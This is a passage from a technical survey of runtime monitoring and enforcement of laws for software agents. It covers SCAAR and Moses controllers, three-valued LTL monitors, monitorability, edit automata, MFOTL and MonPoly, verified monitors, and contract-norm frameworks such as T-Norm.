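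The net still needs a signal when the agent sends a message. The agents in the example are Prolog programs that send messages by calling a clause named sendMessage with two arguments, the message and the receiver. The developer of the agent model records this in a hook, an entry that links the concept "sending a message" to sendMessage and specifies what each argument contains. The generator looks up the hook for each event in the law and inserts a control point, code that reports the event to the control part. The report must include the receiver, because a message from A to another kind of agent does not count.

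In SCAAR, hooks do the event mapping and keep the laws independent of the program. If the developers rewrite the agents, they have to supply new hooks, but the customer's law can stay the same. SCAAR also inserts probes automatically, so developers don't have to place them by hand throughout several agents' programs, a task Chopinaud and colleagues consider slow and error-prone.

### From detecting a violation to preventing it

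Chopinaud and colleagues at first emphasised detecting a violation and letting the agent correct its behaviour. The later *Prevention of Harmful Behaviors Within Cognitive and Autonomous Agents* (Chopinaud, El Fallah-Seghrouchni and Taillibert, 2006) makes prevention the stated aim. Felicíssimo and colleagues, who included Chopinaud, explain that in SCAAR the control part can block an action if the control point comes before it, but the agent can only detect the violation if the control point comes after.

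The choice can also affect the verdict on later events. Suppose A tries to send B four messages, at 0.0, 0.4, 1.2 and 2.5 seconds.

| Time of attempt | Control point after sending | Control point before sending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | lawful | sent |
| 0.4 s | violation, 0.4 s after the last message | blocked |
| 1.2 s | violation, 0.8 s after the last message | sent, 1.2 s after the last message |
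| 2.5 s | lawful, 1.3 s after the last message | sent, 1.3 s after the last message |

The attempt at 1.2 seconds is a violation only if the message at 0.4 seconds was sent. A detecting observer must therefore restart the clock when it finds a forbidden message. Otherwise, it would count from 0.0 seconds and wrongly accept the message at 1.2 seconds. A preventing observer must not restart the clock when it blocks a message, because B never received it.

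Blocking can enforce an obligation about how an agent performs an action, but not an obligation to act. If any payment must be in the national currency, the observer can refuse payments in other currencies. But if an agent has to answer a request within a minute and does nothing, the observer has no action to block.

Preventing violations may also be undesirable. In *Contextual Norm Enforcement*, a chapter of her 2008 doctoral thesis, Carolina Felicíssimo describes a driver agent whose wife goes into labour on the way to their summer home. If nobody is crossing, the agent may reasonably run a red light and pay the fine, but a control part that blocked every violation would make it wait.

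### A law about two agents

The ban on creating unnecessary C agents is harder to check because it involves two agents. B's control part detects when B creates an agent, but only C's control part can detect whether C is available. To avoid a central observer, Chopinaud and colleagues divide the Petri net between the two control parts and pass tokens between them as messages.

Suppose the place meaning "C is available" is in B's control part, and a message takes 5 milliseconds. The exchange then runs as follows.

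1. At 0 milliseconds, C finishes a problem and becomes available. Its control part sends a token to B's control part and stops C.
2. At 5 milliseconds, B's control part receives the token, returns an acknowledgement and checks its part of the law.
3. At 10 milliseconds, the acknowledgement reaches C's control part. The transition fires, and C continues.

If B tries to create another C agent at 7 milliseconds, its control part has the token and detects a violation. At 3 milliseconds, the control part does not have the token yet, so it reports nothing even though C is already available. Stopping C prevents it from taking its next action before B's control part has the token, but does not remove this gap.

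C therefore waits for a full exchange of messages whenever it reports a change that matters to B's half of the net. The wait is 10 milliseconds here, but it would be 200 milliseconds between distant networks if each message took 100 milliseconds, as Minsky and Ungureanu assume. Chopinaud and colleagues describe no time limit after which C may continue without an acknowledgement, so a lost acknowledgement or a failure of B could leave C stopped. They call the scheme a first solution and give no measurements of the delay.

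This law would also be difficult to enforce with Minsky's controllers. A ruling can depend only on one agent's control state, so B's controller could not look up whether C is available. C would have to announce its availability in a message, or all relevant messages would have to go through a coordinating agent. Minsky and Ungureanu show that their mechanism can simulate any central coordinator this way, with comparable efficiency.

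### Inside or outside the agent

Felicíssimo's thesis applies Moses and SCAAR to the same example. A manufacturer in Missouri asks suppliers to quote a price for 100 computers. The laws require prices in dollars that include a state tax. A Japanese supplier first quotes in yen and then in dollars without the tax. With Moses, a controller intercepts the quotes after they leave the supplier but before they reach the manufacturer, and notifies the supplier of the errors. With SCAAR, the supplier's own control part stops the quotes before they leave.

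The example shows that both designs can express and enforce the same laws. It includes program code but no measured delays or counts of missed violations. Felicíssimo also does not discuss what happens if the enforcer malfunctions, the case in which the two designs differ most.

An external controller is a separate process that does not depend on how its agent works, so it can still apply the law to whatever messages the agent sends if the agent crashes or has a bug. SCAAR's control part is inside the agent it checks. Its Petri nets come from the laws, not the agent's program, so a mistake in the program does not automatically reappear in them. But a crash or corrupted memory may disable both the program and its observer. Diaz and colleagues had avoided cooperating workers for a similar reason.

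A verdict is reliable only if every action relevant to the law passes through the instrumentation, and neither placement guarantees this. With an external controller, agents must have no other channel for sending the relevant messages. With SCAAR, every piece of code that can perform the action needs a hook. If A's program contained a second routine for sending messages, without a hook, A could send B a hundred messages per second without creating an event. Designers of monitors for language-model agents later faced the same requirement when they intercepted tool calls.

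SCAAR's advantage is that it can access the agent's internal state, so its laws can refer to goals, plans and knowledge, and to actions that involve no message. An external controller gets this information only if the agent reports it. In the computer purchase, the controllers could detect that the manufacturer expected dollars because the manufacturer had sent a message about it.

However, access to the inside of an agent requires permission to change its program. The developer of a closed system can give that permission, but in an open system the agents belong to other people. Felicíssimo and colleagues therefore give developers the names of the methods their agents must implement, and their system adds the control points to those methods. They acknowledge that this works only if developers accept it. Minsky and Ungureanu's approach requires less from developers, because an agent only has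 to send its messages through a controller.

The placements also allow different responses to a violation. A controller can drop, rewrite or redirect a message and change the agent's budget without the agent's cooperation, but it cannot correct the plan that led to the message. SCAAR notifies the agent of the law it has broken, and the agent then follows the strategy that the developer wrote for that law. For the limit on messages, A might collect its requests and send them together after a second. This may fix the cause of the violation, provided the developer foresaw the violation and the agent can still carry out the strategy.

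The published evidence for SCAAR consists of the demonstration with agents A, B and C and the later examples with Felicíssimo. Chopinaud's doctoral thesis, *Contrôle de l'Emergence de Comportements dans les Systèmes d'Agents Cognitifs Autonomes* (2007), describes a generator written in Prolog, so at least part of the framework was implemented. But the workshop paper and the joint work with Felicíssimo contain no trial with planted faults, no false alarm rate and no measurement of how much the control points slow an agent down. Law-governed interaction has better evidence about speed, but Minsky and Ungureanu don't measure how many violations their controllers catch either.

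Stefania Costantini later developed a way for logical agents, whose programs consist of explicit logical rules, to check temporal-logic conditions on their own behaviour while they run. She argues that certification before deployment is not enough for agents whose beliefs change during operation. A self-checking agent can examine its own reasoning, which an observer of messages cannot do, but the check may also fail if the agent evaluates it with the same faulty reasoning.

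## What an observer can decide from a finite run (2000 onwards)

The designers of Moses and SCAAR showed that their tools could check particular laws. Theorists asked more generally which laws an observer can check at all, even if it receives every event and makes no mistakes. Temporal logic describes complete runs, which may be infinite, whereas an observer has only the finite trace recorded so far. From 2000 onwards, theorists also worked out which laws an observer can enforce, and these include some on which it could never give a verdict.

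### Three verdicts on an unfinished run

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define the verdict on a trace by everything that might still happen after it. They had first proposed the definition in *Monitoring of real-time properties* (2006). For a law written in LTL and a trace u, the verdict is:

- satisfied, if every infinite continuation of u obeys the law;
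- violated, if no infinite continuation of u obeys the law;
- undecided, if some continuations obey the law and others break it.

A trace with the verdict "satisfied" is called a good prefix, and one with the verdict "violated" is called a bad prefix. Both verdicts are final, because when a trace grows, every continuation of the longer trace is also a continuation of the original.

Older versions of LTL for finite traces had only the values true and false, which Bauer and colleagues consider misleading for an observer. For example, a law might say that nobody may delete record 17 until somebody has approved its deletion. Before either event has happened, "false" would be a false alarm, and "true" would wrongly suggest that a violation was no longer possible.

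The definition requires an observer to report a violation as soon as no lawful continuation is left, which may be before the agent does anything forbidden. Suppose the agent must eventually delete record 17 but must delete nothing after a permanent legal freeze. If the freeze comes while record 17 still exists, no continuation can obey both laws, so an observer checking them together reports a violation at that moment. Two observers checking one law each would not detect the conflict. The first would reach no verdict, because its law alone still allows a later deletion, and the second would report a violation only if the agent deleted something.

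Such early detection can require a lot of computation. According to *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018), computing the three-valued verdict on a finite trace is PSPACE-complete. The paper also describes a faster method that computes the verdict on a formula from the verdicts on its parts. In the freeze example, both parts are undecided, so the faster method would also give "undecided" for the combination.

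### From a formula to a monitor

Bauer and colleagues give a procedure that turns any LTL formula into a monitor, here a finite-state machine that reads one event at a time and outputs the verdict. The law for record 17 can serve as an example:

(not delete) until approve

A program builds the monitor in six steps.

1. It takes the formula and its negation.
2. It translates each into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine for infinite runs. Such a machine accepts a run if, while reading it, the machine can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. One automaton accepts the lawful runs and the other the unlawful ones.
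3. For each state of each automaton, it checks whether the automaton would accept any infinite run that started there.
4. It makes exactly the states that pass this check accepting, and now uses the automata to read finite traces. The first accepts a trace if some continuation is lawful, and the second accepts it if some continuation is unlawful.
5. It makes both automata deterministic, so that each trace leads to only one state.
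6. It combines them into one machine and reduces this to the smallest equivalent one. The verdict is "undecided" if both automata accept the trace, "satisfied" if only the first does, and "violated" if only the second does.

For record 17, the first automaton starts in a state where it can read anything except a deletion, and an approval takes it to a state where it can read anything. The second starts in a state where it can read anything except an approval, and a deletion takes it to a state where it can read anything. If the approval comes first, the second automaton cannot continue, so no unlawful continuation exists. If the deletion comes first, the first automaton cannot continue, so no lawful continuation exists. The combined machine has four states, which reduce to three.

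| State | Verdict | After approve(17) | After delete(17) | After any other event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | undecided | Approved | Broken | Waiting |
| Approved | satisfied | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Broken | violated | Broken | Broken | Broken |

Bauer and colleagues build the same machine to detect a fault in which a C++ program starts a parallel thread before finishing its own initialisation.

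In run A of the customer records example, this monitor outputs "satisfied" at step 2, although the verdict on the company's whole law is still undecided.

Writing the law with "weak until" gives the same three states, because no finite trace can show that nobody will ever approve or delete record 17.

For a formula of length n, step 2 can produce automata whose size is exponential in n, and step 5 can cause a second exponential increase. The monitor may therefore have on the order of 2^(2^n) states, which is more than four billion for n = 5. For some formulas, even the smallest deterministic monitor has doubly exponential size. An implementation can avoid the second increase by skipping step 5 and tracking all the states that each automaton could currently be in.

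Bauer and colleagues tested the procedure on a public collection of specifications that Dwyer and colleagues had gathered from real projects. Of its 447 temporal-logic specifications, 108 were labelled LTL, and 97 of these were usable formulas. Where the monitor could reach a definite verdict, its number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula. The worst case therefore seems rare in practice, although the researchers note that the monitors were small partly because of the formulas in this collection.

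*A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) applies the construction beyond ordinary LTL to LTrL, a related logic for systems whose parts run in parallel.

### Why a deadline makes the difference

Suppose the company receives requests from customers and sets the law that every request must eventually get an answer:

always ( request(x) → eventually answer(x) )

This law has the same form as the obligation to delete approved records, so the verdict is "undecided" for every trace. After any trace, the company may still answer all open requests and receive no more, or it may receive one that it never answers. The monitor for one kind of request therefore has only one state.

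Now suppose each request must get an answer within 24 hours:

always ( request(x) → eventually[0,24h] answer(x) )

If a request arrives at time t and the trace extends past t + 24 hours without an answer, every continuation breaks the law, so the trace is a bad prefix. Every run that breaks the law contains such a request and therefore has a bad prefix, which makes the law a safety property. The observer can never reach the verdict "satisfied", because a new request may always arrive and go unanswered.

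The argument assumes that the clock always passes the deadline. In theory, a run could contain infinitely many events within an hour and so never reach the deadline, but theorists usually exclude such runs. In practice, the observer needs a source of time. If it gets the time only from event timestamps, it cannot report a missed deadline until the next event arrives.

Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, give a rule for recognising such laws from their formulas. It applies to metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to LTL. First, one rewrites the formula using only "not", "and" and "until", and counts the negations around each "until" that has no time limit. If all the counts are odd, a monitor can detect every violation. If they are all even, a monitor can detect every satisfaction. For a single kind of request, the law without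 a deadline becomes:

not ( true until ( request and not ( true until answer ) ) )

The outer "until" is inside one negation and the inner one is inside two, so the rule does not guarantee either kind of detection. The deadline gives the inner "until" a time limit, so it no longer counts. That leaves only the outer one, which is inside one negation, so a monitor can detect every violation.

### Which laws are monitorable

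Pnueli and Zaks introduced a general definition of monitorability in 2006. A law is monitorable if every finite trace has some finite continuation that leads to the verdict "satisfied" or "violated". Bauer and colleagues call a trace with no such continuation an ugly prefix, so a law is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. The observer can stop after an ugly prefix because no later event can lead to a verdict.

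For some laws, the prefix becomes ugly only during the run. Suppose an agent must either report to its supervisor at its second step or report infinitely often. If it reports at the second step, the verdict is "satisfied". Otherwise it must report infinitely often, which no finite trace can confirm or refute. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) calls a law weakly monitorable if at least one trace gives a definite verdict, and strongly monitorable if every trace has a continuation that gives one. The reporting law is only weakly monitorable, because no continuation gives a verdict once the agent has failed to report at the second step.

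All safety properties are monitorable. An undecided trace has some continuation that breaks the law, and with a safety property this violation shows after finitely many more events. Co-safety properties are the dual of safety properties: every run that obeys the law has a good prefix. "The agent eventually deletes record 17" is an example, since any trace that contains the deletion is a good prefix. Co-safety properties are also monitorable, because an undecided trace has some continuation that obeys the law, and this shows after finitely many more events.

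Bauer and colleagues show that some monitorable laws belong to neither class. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* gives a simple example, the requirement that failure never occurs and success is eventually reached. It is monitorable by Pnueli and Zaks's definition because a failure at any point would settle the verdict. A run without failures obeys this law if it reaches success and breaks it if it never does, but in both cases the verdict stays "undecided" for ever. A run that never receives the verdict "violated" obeys the law if the law is a safety property, but it may break other monitorable laws.

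In *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (2011), Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier show how a small change can make a law monitorable without solving the original problem. They start with the law that every request must be acknowledged, and add that nobody may send a second request before the first is acknowledged. Two requests in a row now break the law, so a definite verdict is always possible. But if only one request arrives and is never acknowledged, the monitor still reports nothing.

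Some researchers therefore use stricter definitions. Amara and colleagues call a law monitorable only if a monitor can detect every violation or every satisfaction, which excludes the failure-and-success law. The definition matters when choosing a monitoring tool, because a tool that uses the weaker one may accept a law and still miss some violations of it.

By Pnueli and Zaks's definition, 54 of the 97 usable formulas in the specification collection were monitorable. For the other 43, or 44 percent, the monitor had a single state and could never give a definite verdict. This shows that people commonly write requirements that an observer cannot decide. Engineers wrote these specifications for concurrent and reactive systems, however, so the proportion may differ for the laws of autonomous agents.

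A more detailed set of verdicts can make an observer useful for such laws. Falcone and colleagues propose adding verdicts about the trace so far to the final ones. Under the request law, a trace would be "currently false" while any request is open and "currently true" once all are answered. A supervisor could use this to find open requests, although "currently false" does not prove a violation. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020) also uses a richer semantics to get information about laws that the three-valued approach leaves undecided.

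Checking whether a law is monitorable can be difficult. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, reports that the problem is PSPACE-complete for laws given as Büchi automata. For LTL formulas, it is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, and the best known upper bound is exponential space. For laws with real-time limits, *Time for Timed Monitorability* proves that no algorithm can decide monitorability for all nondeterministic timed automata (automata with clocks). The problem is decidable for a deterministic class of timed automata.

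An observer may wait a very long time for a verdict, even on a monitorable law. The same paper therefore defines a stronger form of monitorability, in which a definite verdict must be reachable within a fixed number of events. It also introduces verdicts with a time horizon, which give more detail than "undecided".

### Halting the agent or holding its actions back

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that enforce a law only by halting the program. Such a monitor reads each action before it takes effect and stops the program if the action would break the law. Under the company's deletion law, it would halt the agent when the agent tried to delete an unapproved record.

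Monitors that act by halting the program can enforce only safety properties. While the trace is undecided, the monitor must let the program continue, since it would otherwise stop lawful runs. It can therefore act only on violations that show in a finite trace. Halting the program also cannot make a required event happen.

An observer cannot check every safety property. Falcone and colleagues describe later work showing that a program must also be able to recognise every bad prefix. For example, a law might forbid an agent to start any program that never finishes. An agent breaks this law as soon as it starts such a program, but no algorithm can identify all such programs.

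Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Edit automata*, consider monitors with more powers. An edit automaton can halt the program, suppress an action or insert an additional one. It can therefore hold an action back and release it later. Suppose the records agent must eventually save its log after every deletion, and each save covers all earlier deletions:

always ( delete → eventually save )

This law has the same form as the request law and is not monitorable. An edit automaton can still enforce it by holding back each deletion, and everything after it, until the agent saves the log.

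| Agent's attempt | Monitor releases | Monitor still holds |
|---|---|---|
| delete(17) | nothing | delete(17) |
| open(23) | nothing | delete(17), open(23) |
| save | delete(17), open(23), save | nothing |
| delete(23) | nothing | delete(23) |

If the agent crashes after its last attempt, record 23 remains in the database and the released actions obey the law. The monitor doesn't need to predict whether the agent will save the log, because it holds each deletion until it can release the save right after it. It can therefore enforce the law without reaching a verdict on the agent's unfinished run.

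Falcone and colleagues name two usual requirements for enforcement. Soundness means the released sequence satisfies the law, and transparency means the monitor changes the agent's behaviour as little as possible. The monitor in the example is sound. For lawful runs, it also releases every action in the original order, although some come later than the agent intended.

This method requires points in a lawful run at which the monitor can safely release everything it holds. Falcone and colleagues express this by classifying laws according to their prefixes, the finite beginnings of a run. A prefix satisfies the law if a run that ended there would be acceptable.

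| Class | Condition for an infinite run to obey the law | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | all its prefixes satisfy the law | the agent deletes nothing without approval |
| Guarantee | at least one prefix satisfies the law | the agent deletes record 17 |
| Response | infinitely many prefixes satisfy the law | the agent always saves the log after a deletion |
| Persistence | all but finitely many prefixes satisfy the law | from some point on, the agent opens no records |

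All safety laws and guarantee (also called co-safety) laws are monitorable, and so are their finite combinations with "and" and "or". Only some response laws and only some persistence laws are monitorable.

A monitor that works by holding actions back can enforce only laws in the response class, which includes the safety and guarantee classes. In a run that obeys such a law, the monitor repeatedly reaches a prefix that satisfies the law and can release every action up to that point. The persistence example shows why this does not work for every law. If the agent alternates forever between opening a record and copying it, the run looks acceptable after each copy, so the monitor would release the actions so far, but the infinite run released this way breaks the law.

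The log example would also fail if each deleted record needed its own log entry. An agent might always delete the next record before logging the previous one. Every deletion would eventually be logged, but at least one would always be waiting for its entry, so the monitor would release nothing.

Alechina and colleagues showed that an obligation without a deadline may have no perfect guard. This is consistent with the above because their guard restricts the agent's next steps, whereas an edit automaton can also delay steps the agent has already tried to take.

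A monitor can hold back an action only before it takes effect, so it cannot hold back a deletion that the database has already carried out or a message that its recipient has already read. Delaying an action can also change what the agent does next. In the theory, the agent's sequence of actions is given, and the monitor only delays some of them. But if the records agent saves its log only after the database confirms the deletion, and the monitor holds back the deletion until the log is saved, neither can happen. In the table, holding back open(23) may also stop the agent's work, because the agent cannot use the contents of record 23 until the record is opened.

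Enforcement therefore depends on which actions the monitor controls. Basin, Jugé and colleagues divide actions into controllable and merely observable ones. Khoury and Hallé (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, refine this division, ordering actions by how much control the monitor has over them. For example, a monitor might be able to suppress an action but not perform it.

A deadline can make a law easier to check, but also harder to enforce, because a monitor cannot control time. If a request must be answered within 24 hours, the monitor can detect that it has gone unanswered. But it cannot delay the deadline, and halting the agent would only prevent it from answering. To enforce the law, the monitor would have to be able to send an acceptable answer itself.

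### Which record, and how many hours

LTL formulas use a fixed set of basic statements, such as "a deletion occurs". A separate copy of the monitor for each record can link an approval to the right deletion, but LTL has no variable that stands for any record, and it does not measure elapsed time. Metric first-order temporal logic, or MFOTL, has both. Suppose the company changes its law so that an approval is valid for only 24 hours:

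always, for all x ( delete(x) → once[0,24h] approve(x) )

The variable x ensures that the approval and the deletion concern the same record. The brackets after "once" limit how far back the approval may be.

*Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) presents a method for monitoring such laws. The tool MonPoly implements a version of it for finite tables. In effect, the method looks for counterexamples, which for this law are records that the agent deletes without an approval from the previous 24 hours. The monitor keeps an auxiliary table for each part of the formula that refers to time, so here it needs one table of recent approvals. After each event, it updates this table and does the rest of the check with an ordinary database query that does not refer to earlier events.

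| Time | Event | Valid approvals | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | approve(17) | 17 | none |
| Monday 15:00 | approve(23) | 17, 23 | none |
| Tuesday 08:00 | delete(17) | 17, 23 | none |
| Tuesday 16:00 | delete(23) | none | record 23 |

When the agent deletes record 17, the approval is 23 hours old and still valid. By Tuesday 16:00, both approvals have expired, so the monitor has removed them from the table. The query finds that the agent has deleted record 23 without a valid approval. This monitor also identifies the record, unlike one that only outputs "violated".

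The order in which the monitor evaluates the query matters. "All records without a valid approval" could be an infinite set, because x can stand for any number. Basin and colleagues can represent some infinite sets as automata, which allows unrestricted use of "not". According to *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017), MonPoly's algorithm assumes that the events at each point form finite tables. It can start with the records the agent is deleting and exclude those with a valid approval, so every intermediate result is finite.

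Laws may also refer to the future if they set a time limit. If the agent must delete each record within 24 hours of its approval, the monitor keeps the approval in a table until the deletion occurs or the time runs out. For a record approved on Monday, the monitor may not reach a verdict until Tuesday. The method rejects "eventually" without a time limit, which excludes the request law that never receives a verdict.

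A monitor for an LTL formula has a fixed number of states, so the memory it needs does not grow during the run. An MFOTL monitor has to store data, and the amount depends on the law and the trace. Under the company's original law, approvals never expire, so the monitor has to store every record ever approved. At 10,000 approvals a day for different records, it would hold 3.65 million entries after a year. With the 24-hour limit, it would hold about 10,000, though more on a busy day.

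Basin and colleagues limit this growth by discarding information that is not needed for the current check or any later one. They prove that, under an additional restriction, memory use is at most polynomial in the amount of data that has appeared in the trace. This rules out exponential growth but does not set a fixed maximum.

Early MFOTL also made structured data awkward, because users had to encode lists and trees as tables. *Metric First-order Temporal Logic with Complex Data Types* (2023) adds such structures to the language. Its monitor reads traces directly in JSON, a common text format for structured data. A law could then refer to a field inside a message without a separate program to convert the message.

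### What a correct verdict guarantees

A monitor for such an expressive language is a complicated program, and a bug in it can produce false alarms or conceal violations. *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2019) introduced VeriMon, a monitor with a proof that its algorithm agrees with the definition of the logic. The proof was checked by a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Testing could check this agreement only for selected traces.

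*Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) provides similar assurance for the three-valued version of LTL. It defines that version's meaning directly, proves that the definition agrees with ordinary LTL, and verifies formula progression, a common monitoring technique that replaces the law after each event with what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. For record 17, an approval would replace the law with "true", and a deletion without approval would replace it with "false". The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has checked all the definitions and proofs.

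Such proofs show that a monitor reaches the correct verdict for a given formula and trace, but not that the trace is accurate. Suppose one computer records approvals and another records deletions, and the first computer's clock is two hours fast. The approval of record 23 at 15:00 on Monday is then timestamped 17:00. When the agent deletes the record at 16:00 on Tuesday, the approval appears to be 23 hours old but is really 25 hours old. A verified monitor would evaluate these timestamps correctly and miss the violation. It would also miss a deletion that the instrumentation never reported.

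The proof also does not show that the formula expresses what the company meant. If "24 hours" was supposed to mean one working day, an approval given at 15:00 on Friday should still be valid at 10:00 on Monday. The monitor would report a violation because 67 hours have passed, which is correct under the formula but not under the rule the company intended.

Even if the trace is accurate and the formula is correct, a year without a violation shows only that the recorded deletions followed the rule. The agent may still delete an unapproved record at its next step or in its next run. Ruling that out would require a proof about the agent or a monitor that can block the deletion.

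## Laws with deadlines, exceptions and penalties (2004 onwards)

Laws for companies and people are usually more complicated than "delete nothing without approval". They come into force when something happens, set deadlines, allow exceptions and set penalties for violations. Before a monitor can check such a law, somebody has to state each of these parts exactly, and researchers on multi-agent systems have worked out ways to do so. Some laws can't be made checkable at all, because a law may refer to something that nobody can observe, or checking it may take too much computation. Dastani and colleagues credit this point to Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues (2004).

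### From activation to expiry

Suppose a contract obliges an airport service site to repair engines within seven days of an order. Each order activates a new instance of this law, with its own engine and deadline, and the instance stays in force until it expires. The site fulfils the instance if it repairs the engine in time and violates it otherwise. Some contracts also let the site make good a violation afterwards, for example by paying compensation. The literature calls this repairing or compensating the violation.

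Modgil, Oren and colleagues, in *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, split every law into five parts. They presented the framework in 2009 and extended it in this journal article of 2015. Two of their laws look like this:

| Part | Engine repair | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Type | obligation | obligation |
| Activation | the site receives a repair order at time T | X begins driving |
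| Condition | the engine is repaired, or fewer than seven days have passed since T | X is driving on the left |
| Expiration | the engine is repaired, or seven days have passed since T | X stops driving |
| Target | the service site | X |

The condition is what must be true for the target not to be in violation. For the engine, it includes "fewer than seven days have passed", because without that clause the site would be in violation as soon as an order arrived.

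The effect of an exception depends on where it is placed in the rule. In another example, a buyer who hears that goods are in stock must, within seven days, either cancel the order or accept it and pay, unless the supplier is bankrupt. If bankruptcy only prevented activation, the buyer would still be bound by the obligation if the supplier failed on day three. Modgil and colleagues therefore make bankruptcy an expiry condition, so the obligation ends whenever the supplier goes bankrupt.

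### Obligations to achieve and to maintain

*Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) distinguishes achievement obligations from maintenance obligations. An achievement obligation, such as repairing the engine, requires something to be true at least once during the interval in which the obligation is in force. A maintenance obligation, such as driving on the left, requires something to be true at every instant of that interval.

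A monitor can report that an achievement obligation has been fulfilled as soon as the site repairs the engine, but it can report a violation only when the deadline passes without a repair. It can report a violation of a maintenance obligation at once, but it must wait until the end of the journey to confirm that the driver always kept left.

A driver can also break a maintenance obligation several times. In Modgil and colleagues' framework, the instance switches between "violated" and "not violated" each time the driver changes sides. If the driver spends ten minutes on the right and returns to the left before stopping, the instance expires as fulfilled, even though the monitor has already reported a violation. Whoever imposes penalties must therefore keep that report and not rely on the final status. The Lustre flag that returned to "true" after a missed alarm had the same weakness.

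*Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018) warns that some ways of writing deadlines for achievement obligations let an action satisfy an obligation even if it happened before the obligation was activated. For example, a payment made last week could count as payment of a bill issued today.

### What counts as paying

A contract may require payment, but a monitor receives only facts such as "the bank account of S shows a deposit". A counts-as rule states that such a fact counts as payment. The idea comes from the philosopher John Searle, who explained institutional facts as the result of people collectively agreeing that X counts as Y.

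A badly chosen fact lets agents cheat. Modgil and colleagues consider a buyer's finance department that owes a supplier money. If the department's message "we have paid" counts as payment, the department can send it, keep the money and avoid the penalty. If the supplier's report of a deposit counts as payment, the supplier can withhold the report and have the department punished even though it has paid.

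Modgil and colleagues conclude from this that the parties must agree in advance which facts count as fulfilment or violation, and must also agree who will report those facts. They call the source of these reports a trusted observer. In their framework it only reports facts, and a separate monitor does the checking. A bank could report deposits, for example, and websites or people can report other facts. The parties can also set laws for the trusted observers and the monitor, with penalties for false reports.

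### Monitoring with transition networks

The monitor of Modgil and colleagues represents each law as a transition network, a diagram of states joined by labelled arrows. Every network has the same five states: abstract, activated, violated, not violated and expired. The labels on the arrows come from the parts of the law:

- The activation condition labels the arrow from "abstract" to "activated".
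- The condition labels the arrows that lead to "not violated".
- The negation of the condition labels the arrows that lead to "violated".
- The expiry condition labels the arrows from "violated" and "not violated" to "expired".

When an activation condition becomes true, the monitor copies the network and fills in details such as the engine and the time of the order, so each open order has its own copy, as each connection did in the Toulouse observers.

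A label may require several facts. Only one trusted observer may report each fact, so the monitor doesn't weigh one report against another. In one example, a traffic warden's duty begins when a car is parked on a yellow line between 2 and 3 pm. A parking attendant reports the car and a calendar reports the time. The monitor stores incoming messages and follows the arrow only when it has both reports, each from the right source. Modgil and colleagues contrast this with work by Daskalopulu and colleagues (2002), who assumed that observers could be wrong and combined their reports to estimate the most likely state of the contract.

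The monitor also has to check for violation before it checks for expiry. The warden must post a penalty notice or call a tow truck before leaving, and the duty expires when the warden leaves. A warden who leaves without doing either therefore meets the conditions for violation and expiry at the same moment. If the monitor checked for expiry first, it would move straight from "not violated" to "expired" and report the duty as fulfilled.

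Modgil and colleagues tested a prototype on the engine contract, with one minute standing for one day. An order arrived at 13.00. In one scenario the site sent a message at 13.04 that it had repaired the engine, and the monitor reported the obligation as fulfilled. In another no message came, and at 13.08 the monitor reported a violation. In the other two scenarios the site ordered a part, from a forbidden manufacturer in one and a permitted manufacturer in the other, and the monitor reported both correctly.

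These four prepared scenarios show that the design works as intended, but do not test it against false or missing reports. Modgil and colleagues admit that their counts-as rule for repairs was unwise, because the site could send the message without repairing the engine.

The monitor can also give a simple reason for each verdict by naming the arrow it followed. This identifies the broken condition but not why it was broken. If the site bought from the forbidden manufacturer because the permitted one had run out of stock, the network for the prohibition does not record the shortage. Modgil and colleagues suggest adding networks for such background events, and "danger states" that would warn of a likely violation before it happened.

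### Six euros within 24 hours

Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti (2021) take a different approach, called T-Norm, in *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions*. The designer writes down which sequence of events fulfils a law and which violates it, instead of labelling the law as an obligation or a prohibition. Their main example is a charge for driving in Milan, where anyone who enters the limited-traffic area between 7 am and 7 pm must pay six euros within 24 hours.

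In T-Norm this becomes one rule nested inside another. In plain words:

- When a vehicle enters the area between 7 am and 7 pm, compute a deadline 24 hours later and create an instance with the vehicle's owner as debtor.
- Then, if somebody pays Milan six euros for this entry before the deadline, the owner has fulfilled the instance. Otherwise, the owner has violated it.

Fornara and colleagues translate every such law into three production rules, which are instructions of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". The first creates the instance, the second records fulfilment, and the third records a violation when the deadline passes without a payment. The table shows how the rules apply to a few vehicles.

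| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 18:30 | car A enters | instance for A, deadline Tuesday 18:30 |
| Monday 18:40 | an ambulance enters | no instance, because ambulances are exempt |
| Monday 18:50 | car B enters | instance for B, deadline Tuesday 18:50 |
| Monday 19:20 | car C enters | no instance, because charging has ended |
| Tuesday 09:00 | A's owner pays six euros for Monday's entry | A fulfilled |
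| Tuesday 18:50 | nobody has paid for B | B violated |
| Tuesday 20:00 | B's owner pays six euros | B still violated |

The rule is more specific than the English sentence. The owner owes the money even if somebody else was driving, but anyone may pay it. The payment must name the entry it is for, so last week's payment cannot settle this week's charge. It must also be exactly six euros, paid in one action, so two payments of three euros would leave the owner in violation.

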